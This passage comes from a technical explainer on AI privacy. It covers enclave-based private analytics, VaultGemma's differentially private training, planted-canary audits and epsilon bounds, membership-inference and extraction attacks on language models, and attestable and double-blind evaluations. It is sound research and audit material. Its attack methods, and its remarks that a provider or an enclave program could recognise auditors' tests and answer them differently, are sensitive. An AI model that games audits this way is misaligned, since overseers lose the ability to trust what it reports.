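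Each phone encrypts its candidate words and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process them. A key service running in an enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to attested programs on that list. Those programs limit how many words each phone can contribute, total the counts, add noise to the totals, and discard any word whose noisy count is too low. Google's analysts receive only the final list of words.

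The key service also enforces the privacy budget. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service stores the record of past analyses together with the decryption keys, in the memory of several enclaves. An operator who restarted all the enclaves to erase that record would also destroy the keys, making the uploads unreadable. This solves the problem of the old counter on the MLCapsule customer's disk.

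*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a newer use of the system in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. Phones upload some transcripts from users who have turned on a setting to help improve the app. Inside the enclave, the 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3 assigns each transcript a topic, such as reminders or business meetings. Another program counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise to the counts and releases the results.

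Google's developers can change the model's prompt without asking users to approve a new policy. They could even write a prompt that singled out one person. But the model handles one upload at a time and the system resets it afterwards, so that person's transcript can affect only its own entry in the count, and the noise hides any single entry. Chiron and DLBox have to restrain potentially malicious code at every step, whereas this system applies its rule to what leaves the enclave, so the step before the count can do almost anything.

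The output step must not itself leak private data, however. The program needs a cap on how many topics one upload can count towards, and it chooses the cap based on what is typical of the data. Cheu and colleagues show that an attacker could surround one real upload with 99 fakes, arranged so that the real one determined the cap. An exact cap would then reveal something about that upload, so the program chooses the cap with a differentially private method too, using a separate random share of the uploads. The guarantee holds even if every other upload is fake, because the definition of differential privacy makes no assumption about the other records.

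### Whose data the epsilon protects

An ε means little without its privacy unit, the amount of data that counts as one record. Lagzdin and Ramage state an ε of 1 per user, while the technical paper by Cheu and colleagues defines the unit as one upload from a device. The two guarantees match only if each user contributes a single upload. If a phone contributed ten transcripts to the same count, adding the ε for each would give its owner an ε of 10, which is a very weak guarantee.

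Cheu and colleagues say that a guarantee per user per week requires careful scheduling of uploads, and they plan to have the attested program group uploads by user. The user-level figure of 1 appears again in slides published in 2026 by USENIX, a computing association. At the time, the system still ran only on CPU enclaves and handled on the order of 100,000 inputs per batch.

Outsiders can check much of this. Google publishes the source code of the key service and the processing programs, and anyone can rebuild them and compare the result with the hashes in a public log. The policy for an analysis fixes ε, δ, the algorithm that adds the noise and the number of times the system may use each upload. Phones upload data only if the policy and the key service's software are in the log, so Google can't secretly show one policy to auditors and another to users. Outsiders still have to judge whether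 the code implements the algorithm correctly, and planted records can help test a claimed ε.

The key service erases old keys on schedule, but it takes the time from the operator's clock, so users can't verify that it deletes them by a particular date. Cheu and colleagues also exclude side channels, including the lengths of encrypted data, running times and patterns of memory access. An operator who learned a transcript's topic through these channels would bypass the noise.

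### A language model trained with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (2025) applies the same definition to a whole language model. Google trained the model, which has 1 billion parameters, from scratch on the 13 trillion tokens it had used for Gemma 2. The weights are public, but Google used no enclave or attestation, so outsiders have to rely on Google's account of how it trained the model. A developer could give stronger evidence of its training process by training in an attested enclave.

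Training normally averages the gradients from a batch of text to decide how to adjust the weights. For VaultGemma, the program computed a separate gradient for each 1,024-token sequence and shortened any gradient that exceeded a fixed length, which capped each sequence's influence. It then added random noise to the combined gradient, as in the noisy count, but to a long list of numbers instead of one. The privacy budget had to cover 100,000 such updates. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, because the noise that hides one sequence distorts the average less when the batch is large.

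The result is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. An ε of 2 would allow an attacker to be right about membership up to 88% of the time, but it protects much better against extraction. Suppose one sequence contains a random nine-digit number, and a model trained without that sequence would produce the number with a probability of one in a billion. Training on the sequence could raise that probability to at most e² × 10⁻⁹ + δ, or about 7.5 in a billion. A model trained without differential privacy could memorise the number and produce it almost every time.

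Specialists usually want δ to be well below one divided by the number of records, and VaultGemma's is not. Its training data amount to roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so with this δ the definition of differential privacy alone would permit a program that published one or two of them in full, though VaultGemma's training doesn't work that way.

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation on about a million samples of its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens of each sample and found no case where the next 50 matched, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a rate below 0.1% for ordinary models trained on similar data, so most samples would have passed anyway, and VaultGemma's small size may also have helped. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports much lower rates than earlier models had, without using differential privacy. But a low test rate is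 weak evidence about a particular record that the test left out, or about an attacker who samples many times, whereas the mathematical guarantee covers both cases.

Privacy protection considerably lowered VaultGemma's quality. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma*, that the noise makes training less stable. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a slightly larger OpenAI model from 2019.

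| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in everyday scenes) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design than VaultGemma, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between them. The large loss on general knowledge is to be expected, though, because a model that can't learn much from any single sequence will struggle with facts that appear in only a few.

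### Repeated facts, secret weights and prompts

The guarantee weakens when the same information appears in several records. Google's training data could include a document up to seven times, and *VaultGemma* treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. For seven copies of one sequence, the combined ε could reach 14. Because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, a model that would almost never produce a phone number without those copies could produce it quite often with them. A long medical file would also fill many sequences, and a person's address might appear in hundreds of unrelated documents. To protect a patient, a hospital would have to treat the patient as the unit and cap the combined influence of everything in that patient's file, which requires more noise or more patients.

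Differential privacy also lets a model learn what is true of people in general. If a model learns from other patients that a certain drug causes a rash, it can guess that Ana's rash came from the drug, whether or not her record was in the training data.

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training records, but it doesn't protect the weights. Others can still copy a secret model through distillation. The noise added during VaultGemma's training doesn't hide the model's width either, since every answer still passes through the same last layer.

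Private training also doesn't protect data that reaches the model later. If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own notes in the ordinary way, the model can memorise them, and the original ε doesn't apply to those notes. Users' prompts also arrive after training, and a service can't hide a prompt from the person who receives the answer by adding this kind of noise, because a useful answer has to depend heavily on the prompt.

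## Measuring training-data leakage with planted records

A developer can measure how much a model leaks about its training data by planting artificial records, called canaries, in that data before training. The developer knows exactly which canaries went in and how many times. They can then compare the model's behaviour on these canaries with its behaviour on similar records left out of training. The difference measures leakage and, with statistical analysis, can also test a claimed ε.

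None of the experiments described here used an enclave. Most needed only the trained model's token probabilities, which an enclave-hosted service can return or withhold.

### A coin flip for every record

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a language model on letters about its patients. Its developers write 1,000 letters about invented patients, each containing a random nine-digit number, and flip a coin for each letter to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the developers run all 1,000 letters through the model and use the probabilities it returns to compute its loss on each number. A low loss suggests that the letter was in the training data.

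The coin flips make the two groups alike in everything except training. If the developers had instead included the first 500 letters they wrote in the training data, and their style had changed along the way, a difference in the losses might only reflect that change.

The developers then choose a threshold and flag every letter with a loss below it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of included letters that they flag, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of excluded letters that they flag. Suppose 500 letters were included and 500 were excluded. One attack flags 100 included letters and 5 excluded ones, so its TPR is 20% and its FPR is 1%. Another flags 300 included letters and 205 excluded ones, so its TPR is 60% and its FPR is 41%. Both attacks classify 595 of the 1,000 letters correctly, an average accuracy of 59.5%.

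The attack with the 1% FPR is much more useful to an attacker. It misses most of the included letters, but 95% of the letters it flags were in the training data, compared with 59% for the other attack. As with the traffic classifiers, false alarms matter even more when the target is rare. If only one candidate in 100 was in the training data, 17% of the 1% FPR attack's flags would be right, compared with only 1.5% of the other attack's.

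*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard, although some had respectable average accuracy. *LeakBoost* (2026) still reports results this way.

Many studies also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC has the same weakness as average accuracy.

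### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure for a single planted record, which they named exposure. The developer writes a sentence with a blank, fills the blank at random and plants the result. After training, the developer ranks everything that could have gone in the blank by the probability the model gives it. If R is the set of possibilities, then

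exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

Here is an invented ranking for the sentence "The door code is ___", with eight possible codes.

| Rank | Code | Probability | Exposure if this is the planted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 2 | 411 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 3 | 902 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 350 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 5 | 268 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 733 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 586 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 129 | 0.05 | 0 |

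If the developer planted 417, an attacker who tries the codes in this order gets it on the first guess. Without the model, the attacker would need 4.5 guesses on average. Each extra unit of exposure halves the number of guesses. An exposure of 1 is unremarkable, because a code that was never in the training data has an even chance of landing in the top half of the list.

Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news. A model trained on the collection ranked that number first among the billion possibilities, which gives an exposure of about 30. The second-ranked number differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely. Greedy decoding would still have missed the planted number, because the model's most likely first digit was 0.

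Scoring a billion alternatives takes a lot of computation, so the developer can score a random sample and estimate the rank from that. If the developer sets the threshold just high enough to catch the planted record, the false-positive rate (the share of unplanted alternatives also caught) is 2 to the power of minus the exposure, or one in 1,024 for an exposure of 10.

How much a model memorises depends heavily on how much other text is in its training data. An English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs gave a canary 1,000 times its chance probability when the data contained one copy, and memorised it completely when the data contained four. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, was trained on over a billion sequences. A canary had negligible exposure in that model when it was very rare, and its exposure reached only 10 with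 10,000 copies.

Training settings also affect how much a model memorises. Carlini and colleagues trained two models with different settings to nearly the same accuracy, but one memorised the same canary much more than the other. A developer who measured only accuracy would have had no reason to choose the model that memorised less. Stopping training early didn't prevent memorisation, because exposure had already built up by the time the model performed best on new text.

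### A lower bound on epsilon

Exposure measures the risk to one record in one model. Testing a claimed ε requires a measurement based on the definition of differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any set of outputs.

Let D be the training data with the canary and D′ the same data without it. Take S to be the set of all trained models that would lead the auditor to say "included". The probability that training on D produces a model in S is the TPR, and the probability that training on D′ does so is the FPR. The definition then gives

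TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

and rearranging it gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an auditor trains 500 models with the record and 500 without it, and says "included" for 100 of the first group and 5 of the second. The TPR is 0.20 and the FPR is 0.01. If δ is negligible, the estimate is ln(0.20/0.01) = ln 20, or about 3.0.

Chance could have inflated that figure, so the auditor replaces the TPR with the lowest value reasonably consistent with 100 successes in 500, and the FPR with the highest value reasonably consistent with 5 false alarms in 500. Exact binomial limits, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrong, are 0.166 and 0.0232. With 95% confidence, ε is therefore at least ln(0.166/0.0232), or about 2.0. Most of the drop comes from the FPR, because five false alarms are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

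The table applies the same calculation to other results.

| Models in each group | "Included" when it was | "Included" when it wasn't | Estimate of ε | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 300 | 205 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | Infinite | 4.9 |

The attacks in the first and third rows are both right 59.5% of the time, but the one with few false alarms proves a far larger leak. As the last row shows, even an attack that is never wrong can't prove an ε above 4.9 with 1,000 models, because 500 runs without a false alarm show only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.7%. An audit of this size therefore couldn't disprove a claimed ε of 8, however badly the training program leaked.

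The proof that accompanies a differentially private program gives an upper limit on ε, and the audit gives a lower limit. If a developer claims an ε of 1 and an audit finds at least 2, either the proof or the code almost certainly contains a mistake. Attestation can't reveal the mistake, because it only confirms which program ran. If the audit instead finds at least 0.5, the result is consistent with the claim, and the true value lies between 0.5 and 1 if the proof and code are right.

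### Auditing with one training run

Few developers can afford to train a large model 1,000 times. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to audit with a single run. The auditor creates many records and flips a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores all the records, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were excluded, and makes no guess about the rest.

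The auditor can't just measure the TPR and FPR over these records and apply the earlier calculation, because that calculation's confidence limits assume that every guess is an independent trial. Here, all the guesses depend on the same trained model and the same random noise, so if the noise happens to hide little in that run, many guesses may succeed together. The coin flips also change hundreds of records at once, while ε limits the effect of changing one. The standard rule for groups multiplies ε by the size of the group, which would make the bound too weak to use.

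Steinke and colleagues avoided this by bounding the total number of correct guesses. When δ is zero, an auditor should be right about one coin flip with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). They proved that the total is no more likely to be large than the number of heads in independent tosses of a coin with that bias. The proof relies on the independence of the coin flips that chose the records, so the guesses don't have to be independent.

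For example, an auditor who makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right would estimate ε as ln(80/20), or about 1.4. But an auditor with a 72% chance of being right on each guess would still get 80 or more right about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore claim only that ε is at least ln(0.72/0.28), or a little under 1. If all 100 guesses were right, this lower bound would be about 3.5.

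A positive δ weakens the result because the proof must allow for a program that occasionally reveals many answers at once. Steinke and colleagues illustrated this with a simple calculation in which the auditor sees each of 100,000 coin flips through random noise. The true ε was 4.38 for a δ of 10⁻⁵, but their best bound was 2.675, even though 1,439 of 1,510 guesses were right. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) confirms that careful tuning doesn't close this gap for the same kind of noise.

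They also tried the method on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 5,000 planted examples. For claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. But the auditor in this test saw the weights after every training step and planted artificial gradients instead of images. An outside caller could do neither with a model trained in an enclave. The researchers also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they admit lowers the confidence somewhat.

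The audit was much weaker when the auditor could plant only images and see only the final model. Adding ordinary training data, which real models need to be useful, weakened it further. Planting more canaries didn't always help, perhaps because the model couldn't memorise them all.

Canaries can also interfere with one another. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) propose designing each one to be easy to detect while affecting the others as little as possible. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes another variant, in which the auditor groups the canaries into sets of K, trains on one from each set and guesses which one was used.

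### Better canaries for language models

Developers of large language models have often tested for memorisation by planting sequences of random tokens, called canaries, in the training data, and concluded that their models memorise little. Yet researchers have extracted long passages from such models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of canary explains much of this contradiction. Researchers extracting text look for whatever the model memorised best, while a random sequence may be very different from the text it memorises most easily.

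The researchers tested ten open-weight models with up to 3 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each canary was a piece of ordinary text followed by one secret token. In the simplest version, the secret token was random. In others, it was one of the rarest tokens in the data, or a token that seldom follows the one before it. The most artificial version used a new token that they had added to the model's vocabulary, so the model could not have seen it anywhere else.

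The researchers fine-tuned the models on conversations in which people describe themselves, training each model about once on each included canary. They then judged which canaries had been included using only the loss, computed from the final model's log-probabilities. The table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for five of the models; guessing would give 1%.

| Model | Random token | Rare token | Unlikely pair | New token |
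|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.8% | 22.0% | 25.8% | 46.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the new token raised the detection rate from 4.2% to 49.6%. A developer who had planted only random tokens would have greatly underestimated how much the model could leak. But the new token did worse than a random token on Llama 3.2 1B, while the unlikely pairs beat random tokens on all ten models.

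In these tests, the researchers trained the models to predict only the secret token, just as fine-tuning often trains a model to predict only the answer to a prompt. When they trained the models to predict the whole text, as in ordinary pre-training, detection with the new token fell to 13.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.8% for Llama 3.2 1B.

Panda and colleagues then used the one-run method to audit models fine-tuned with differential privacy at a claimed ε of 4. They prepared 1,000 canaries, included half in the training data and made 100 guesses about which were included. Across four ways of fine-tuning GPT-2 small, the new token gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.97 at 95% confidence, and random tokens gave 0.09. The highest single result, 1.29, came from the unlikely pairs. They describe this as the first audit of language-model training to get a useful bound from the final model alone,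 without training other models for comparison.

The bound of about 1 also required favourable conditions. The researchers replaced the ordinary text in each canary with random tokens, and the model saw each canary about 100 times. The bound was zero when the model saw each canary only about once, and also when the researchers trained it on the whole text.

A bound of zero shows only that one particular test found no leak, and the model may still leak. With the same training settings and the same claimed ε of 4, the random tokens gave a bound of zero or close to it, while better canaries proved a leak of around 1. A future canary or attack may prove a larger one.

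### Membership tests on ordinary text

Planted records can be unusual by design, so tests that use them don't establish how easily an attacker could recognise ordinary training text. Attacks on large language models had mostly done badly at this, but it wasn't clear whether the models leaked little or the attacks were weak. The best attacks require training many shadow models (here called reference models), some with the text in question and some without it, and training even one large language model is expensive.

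For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on random halves of collections of web text. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models. For each text, they checked whether the target model's loss was a better match for the losses of reference models trained on that text or of those that weren't. If the losses cluster around 2.9 for models trained on the text and 3.0 for the others, a target loss of 2.91 suggests that the target was trained on the text too.

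This attack clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When the target model was trained for one pass on the usual amount of data for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, with about a billion. Going from 128 to 256 reference models barely helped. The attacker needed a large supply of similar training data and the target model's loss on each text, which requires token probabilities.

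More passes over the data made the attack more successful. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten, although the TPR at the lowest false-positive rates sometimes fell. Fine-tuning on a small private collection is often closer to the ten-pass case. The results also may not hold for today's much larger models, since the tests stopped at a billion parameters.

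A text that was easy to identify as training data wasn't necessarily easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently called members of one model's training data, 713 were. An attacker who knew the first 50 tokens of the most extractable of these would still need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. A hospital worried that outsiders might learn who its patients are should therefore test for membership directly, because a model that passes an extraction test could still fail a membership test.

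Some studies had reported much better results for membership attacks on large models, with AUCs around 0.8. Many of them couldn't randomly assign texts to be members or non-members, because the developers had already trained the models. They used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and text from after it as non-members, so the two groups differed in more than membership. If the training data end in 2023, an article that reports the result of a 2024 election can't be a member, and anyone can tell this without querying the model. The model's loss may also be higher on the newer article because the events are unfamiliar. A similar problem arises if the two groups cover different topics.

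*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that a range of attacks often did little better than guessing when members and non-members instead came from the same pool. It attributed this partly to training models on each text only once. The high scores from date-based tests are therefore poor evidence that an attacker can recognise individual training texts, though the low scores from same-pool tests don't show that the models are safe.

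Some strings already in the training data can serve as canaries. Rossi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, point to cryptographic hashes, SSH keys (long random codes used for logging in to computers) and shortened web links. Because these strings are random and follow a known format, an auditor can generate as many new ones as they need and be almost certain that the long ones weren't in the training data. The new strings come from the same distribution as the real ones, so they can't be told apart by date or topic. An auditor can therefore test a model after training, provided they know some of the strings in its training data. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the same idea.

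### When only synthetic text is released

An organisation that does not want outsiders to query its model could fine-tune the model on private records inside an enclave, have it write artificial records of the same kind, and release only those. Researchers could then study, for example, made-up patient letters that resemble the real ones.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested whether the released synthetic text still reveals who was in the training data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on two public collections that stood in for private data, one of 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and the other of 120,000 news articles. The attacker saw only the synthetic text and couldn't choose a prompt or see the model's probabilities.

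In one version of the attack, the attacker counts short word sequences in the synthetic text to estimate how likely the canary's wording is. If the canary contains "a gloriously muddled heist" and that phrase appears unusually often in the synthetic reviews, the canary is more likely to have been in the training data. In another version, the attacker looks for the synthetic records most similar to the canary. Attacks of this kind reached an AUC of 0.71 on the film reviews and 0.66 on the news.

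Releasing only synthetic text reduced the leakage. A canary had to appear about eight times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model's own probabilities. The researchers planted each canary more than once to make the effects easier to measure, so the results don't show the risk to a record that appears only once.

Canaries made of improbable words work best when an auditor can see the model's probabilities, but they work poorly when the auditor has only synthetic text. A model may memorise such a canary but is unlikely to write it when someone asks for a film review. Meeus and colleagues did better with canaries that begin like an ordinary review and end in improbable words. The ordinary beginning makes the model more likely to start reproducing the canary, and the improbable ending leaves a recognisable trace. An auditor who tested synthetic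 text with random strings alone could easily miss the leak.

### Canaries and real records

A canary is most informative about records that resemble it. A token newly added to the vocabulary can't appear in a patient's letter, so a high detection rate for such tokens doesn't mean that an attacker could identify half the hospital's patients. Differential privacy has to protect every possible record, however strange, so extreme canaries are the right choice for testing a claimed ε. To estimate the risk to typical patients, the developer needs canaries that look like typical letters. *The Secret Sharer* gives similar advice.

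*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) has a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The resulting canaries are unusual enough to detect but closer to real text than random tokens are. The paper also suggests that users may find an audit more reassuring if it uses records like theirs.

Canaries can also make the risk look too small. If a patient's address appears in 30 letters, a canary planted once is a poor measure of how well the model remembers that address. The developer can plant some canaries once and others 30 times to cover both cases. Real records may also contain patterns that nobody thought to imitate, such as every member of a family mentioning the same rare illness. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which measures how fine-tuned models memorise planted secrets, warns against treating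 its measurements as privacy guarantees for natural training records.

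## Auditing a model that stays inside the enclave

A developer can measure leakage with planted records because it controls the training data and can read the model's probabilities. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a hospital checking a supplier's claims, may be unable to do either. What the auditor can measure depends on whether the provider offers only text answers, also gives token probabilities, or lets the auditor's own code run inside the enclave beside the weights.

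### Text, probabilities or code inside the enclave

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. It describes two levels of access between black-box and white-box. Grey-box access provides some internal information, such as token probabilities. De facto white-box access lets auditors run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters. An enclave can provide de facto white-box access because the audit code inside it can read the weights, but only an agreed result leaves.

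The table applies these levels to the kinds of leakage described so far.

| Leakage | Text answers only | Token probabilities too | Audit code inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Sampling finds some but misses rare outputs | Exact probability of a known passage | The same for every training record, if the provider loads the records |
| Membership | Weak tests | Loss on planted records | Loss and gradients |
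| Weights | Quality of a copy trained on the answers | Sometimes the width and last layer | Simulated theft, checked against the real weights |
| Hidden instructions | Guesses from the answers | Better guesses | Guesses checked against the real instructions |
| Message sizes and timing | Tests on the network | Tests on the network | Code inside can't see the network |

A provider that recognises an auditor's account or questions can treat them differently from a customer's. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who can only query the system also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, so refusals can hide how much the model has memorised. End-to-end encryption helps a little, because an operator who can't read the prompts can't pick out the auditor's. But the program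 inside the enclave could still contain a rule that treats test questions differently.

Token probabilities allow much better membership tests if the service scores text the auditor supplies. A service that returns only the five most likely tokens gives no probability for a planted digit that ranks sixth. The provider can also round the probabilities or add noise. It has a legitimate reason to do so, because detailed probabilities can reveal the model's last layer. It could give detailed probabilities to the auditor alone, but then the auditor would be testing a different interface from the one customers use.

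Code inside the enclave can do nearly everything someone holding the weights could, but the weights don't include the training data. Casper and colleagues put data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Without the training records, an auditor who gets a convincing patient letter from the model can't tell whether the model memorised it or made it up. A provider could also recognise the planted records and delete them before training, and the audit would then find no leakage. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence about the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning, points out that testing a model's behaviour can't confirm that its developer followed the agreed procedure.

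Others have defended black-box audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. They point out that auditors can easily query an AI system many times, and that the results reflect how it behaves in practice. They do not specify when auditors need more access. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

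Querying is a good way to measure what customers can extract today, as long as the auditor gets the same service as they do, but it is poor evidence that a model doesn't leak, because an attacker may have months and many accounts while an auditor may have a few weeks. Audit code inside the enclave can compute in one pass the probability of a passage that a caller might see once in 100,000 attempts. But a successful attack that uses gradients overstates the danger from callers, who can't compute them. A thorough leakage audit would therefore measure memorisation from inside the enclave and test the service from outside.

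### How an attestable audit works

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. An enclave starts from a public software image, and both parties check its attestation. The provider then uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and test data. The enclave runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, and the code returns a single overall result, such as an accuracy score.

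The hardware signs a measurement of the software image, together with any data the running program supplies, in this case the result and hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The hardware doesn't examine the model, so the signature is only as reliable as the program that computed the hashes. Schnabl and colleagues therefore publish the image and the scripts that build it. The signed statement goes into a public log.

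When the provider later offers the model to customers, another enclave fetches this statement and refuses to run any model with a different hash. With each answer, the enclave signs a new statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A customer who receives a harmful answer can show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

The design also lets a provider compress a model inside an enclave by storing each weight in fewer bits. The enclave signs a statement linking the compressed version to the original, so the provider can audit the compressed version and serve the original. This would be risky for a leakage audit because rounding the weights can make members harder to distinguish from non-members, as Yang and colleagues' defence did for image classifiers. The original could therefore leak more than the compressed version that passed.

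The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The two CPU runs in the table used a compressed model, while the GPU run used an uncompressed one.

| | Enclave | Processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
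| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU, not the enclave's.) Most of the extra cost comes from working without a GPU, which newer hardware makes unnecessary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after software and configuration changes, confidential inference runs almost as fast as ordinary inference.

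A third processor run, with more cores and no enclave, got 48.6% of the exam answers right. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to random sampling. With 500 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by four percentage points. The signature proves that one run scored 51.4%, but another run of the same model could score differently.

Customers still have to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave technology and runs the cloud. They also have to trust the auditor's choice of tests, because a hash of secret test data doesn't reveal whether the questions were good. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the same problem with secret software, whose measurement doesn't reveal how it behaves. He proposes running automated checks on the source code inside an enclave and signing the results, together with proof that the running program came from that source.

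Schnabl and colleagues measured accuracy, summary quality and toxicity, but not leakage. They acknowledge that customers might still extract the model through prompts, and cite Carlini and colleagues' attack on the last layer. A model could therefore pass the audit, run in the correct enclave and still leak part of its weights.

### Pilots with real organisations

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for joint work on private data, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it on an H100 enclave. GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology data set were harmless stand-ins for the secret model and the secret test. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including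 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. Most of the time went on writing, reviewing and approving the computation, even with everyone on the same call.

The first pilots with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The main aim was to keep test questions from developers, who might train on them and inflate their models' later scores. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't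 see the prompts or answers.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions, such as adding two arrays, that can't send data over a network. This didn't work for Gemini, which relied on too much proprietary code for anyone to inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google also provided the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The pilot therefore gave AVERI less independent assurance than the design is meant to provide, though more than a contract alone would have.

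AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. For measuring leakage, they had much the same access as a customer, except that the provider couldn't see their questions. The report gives no scores and describes no tests for memorised text, membership in the training data or recovery of weights.

Related projects also focus on performance and safety. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports on a service for evaluating medical models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists earlier uses of enclaves to certify a model's performance, fairness and safety. None of the pilots described here measured leakage through a model's outputs, but the same setup could do so if the audit code ran a test with planted records and released only the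 resulting lower bound on ε.

### What a score gives away

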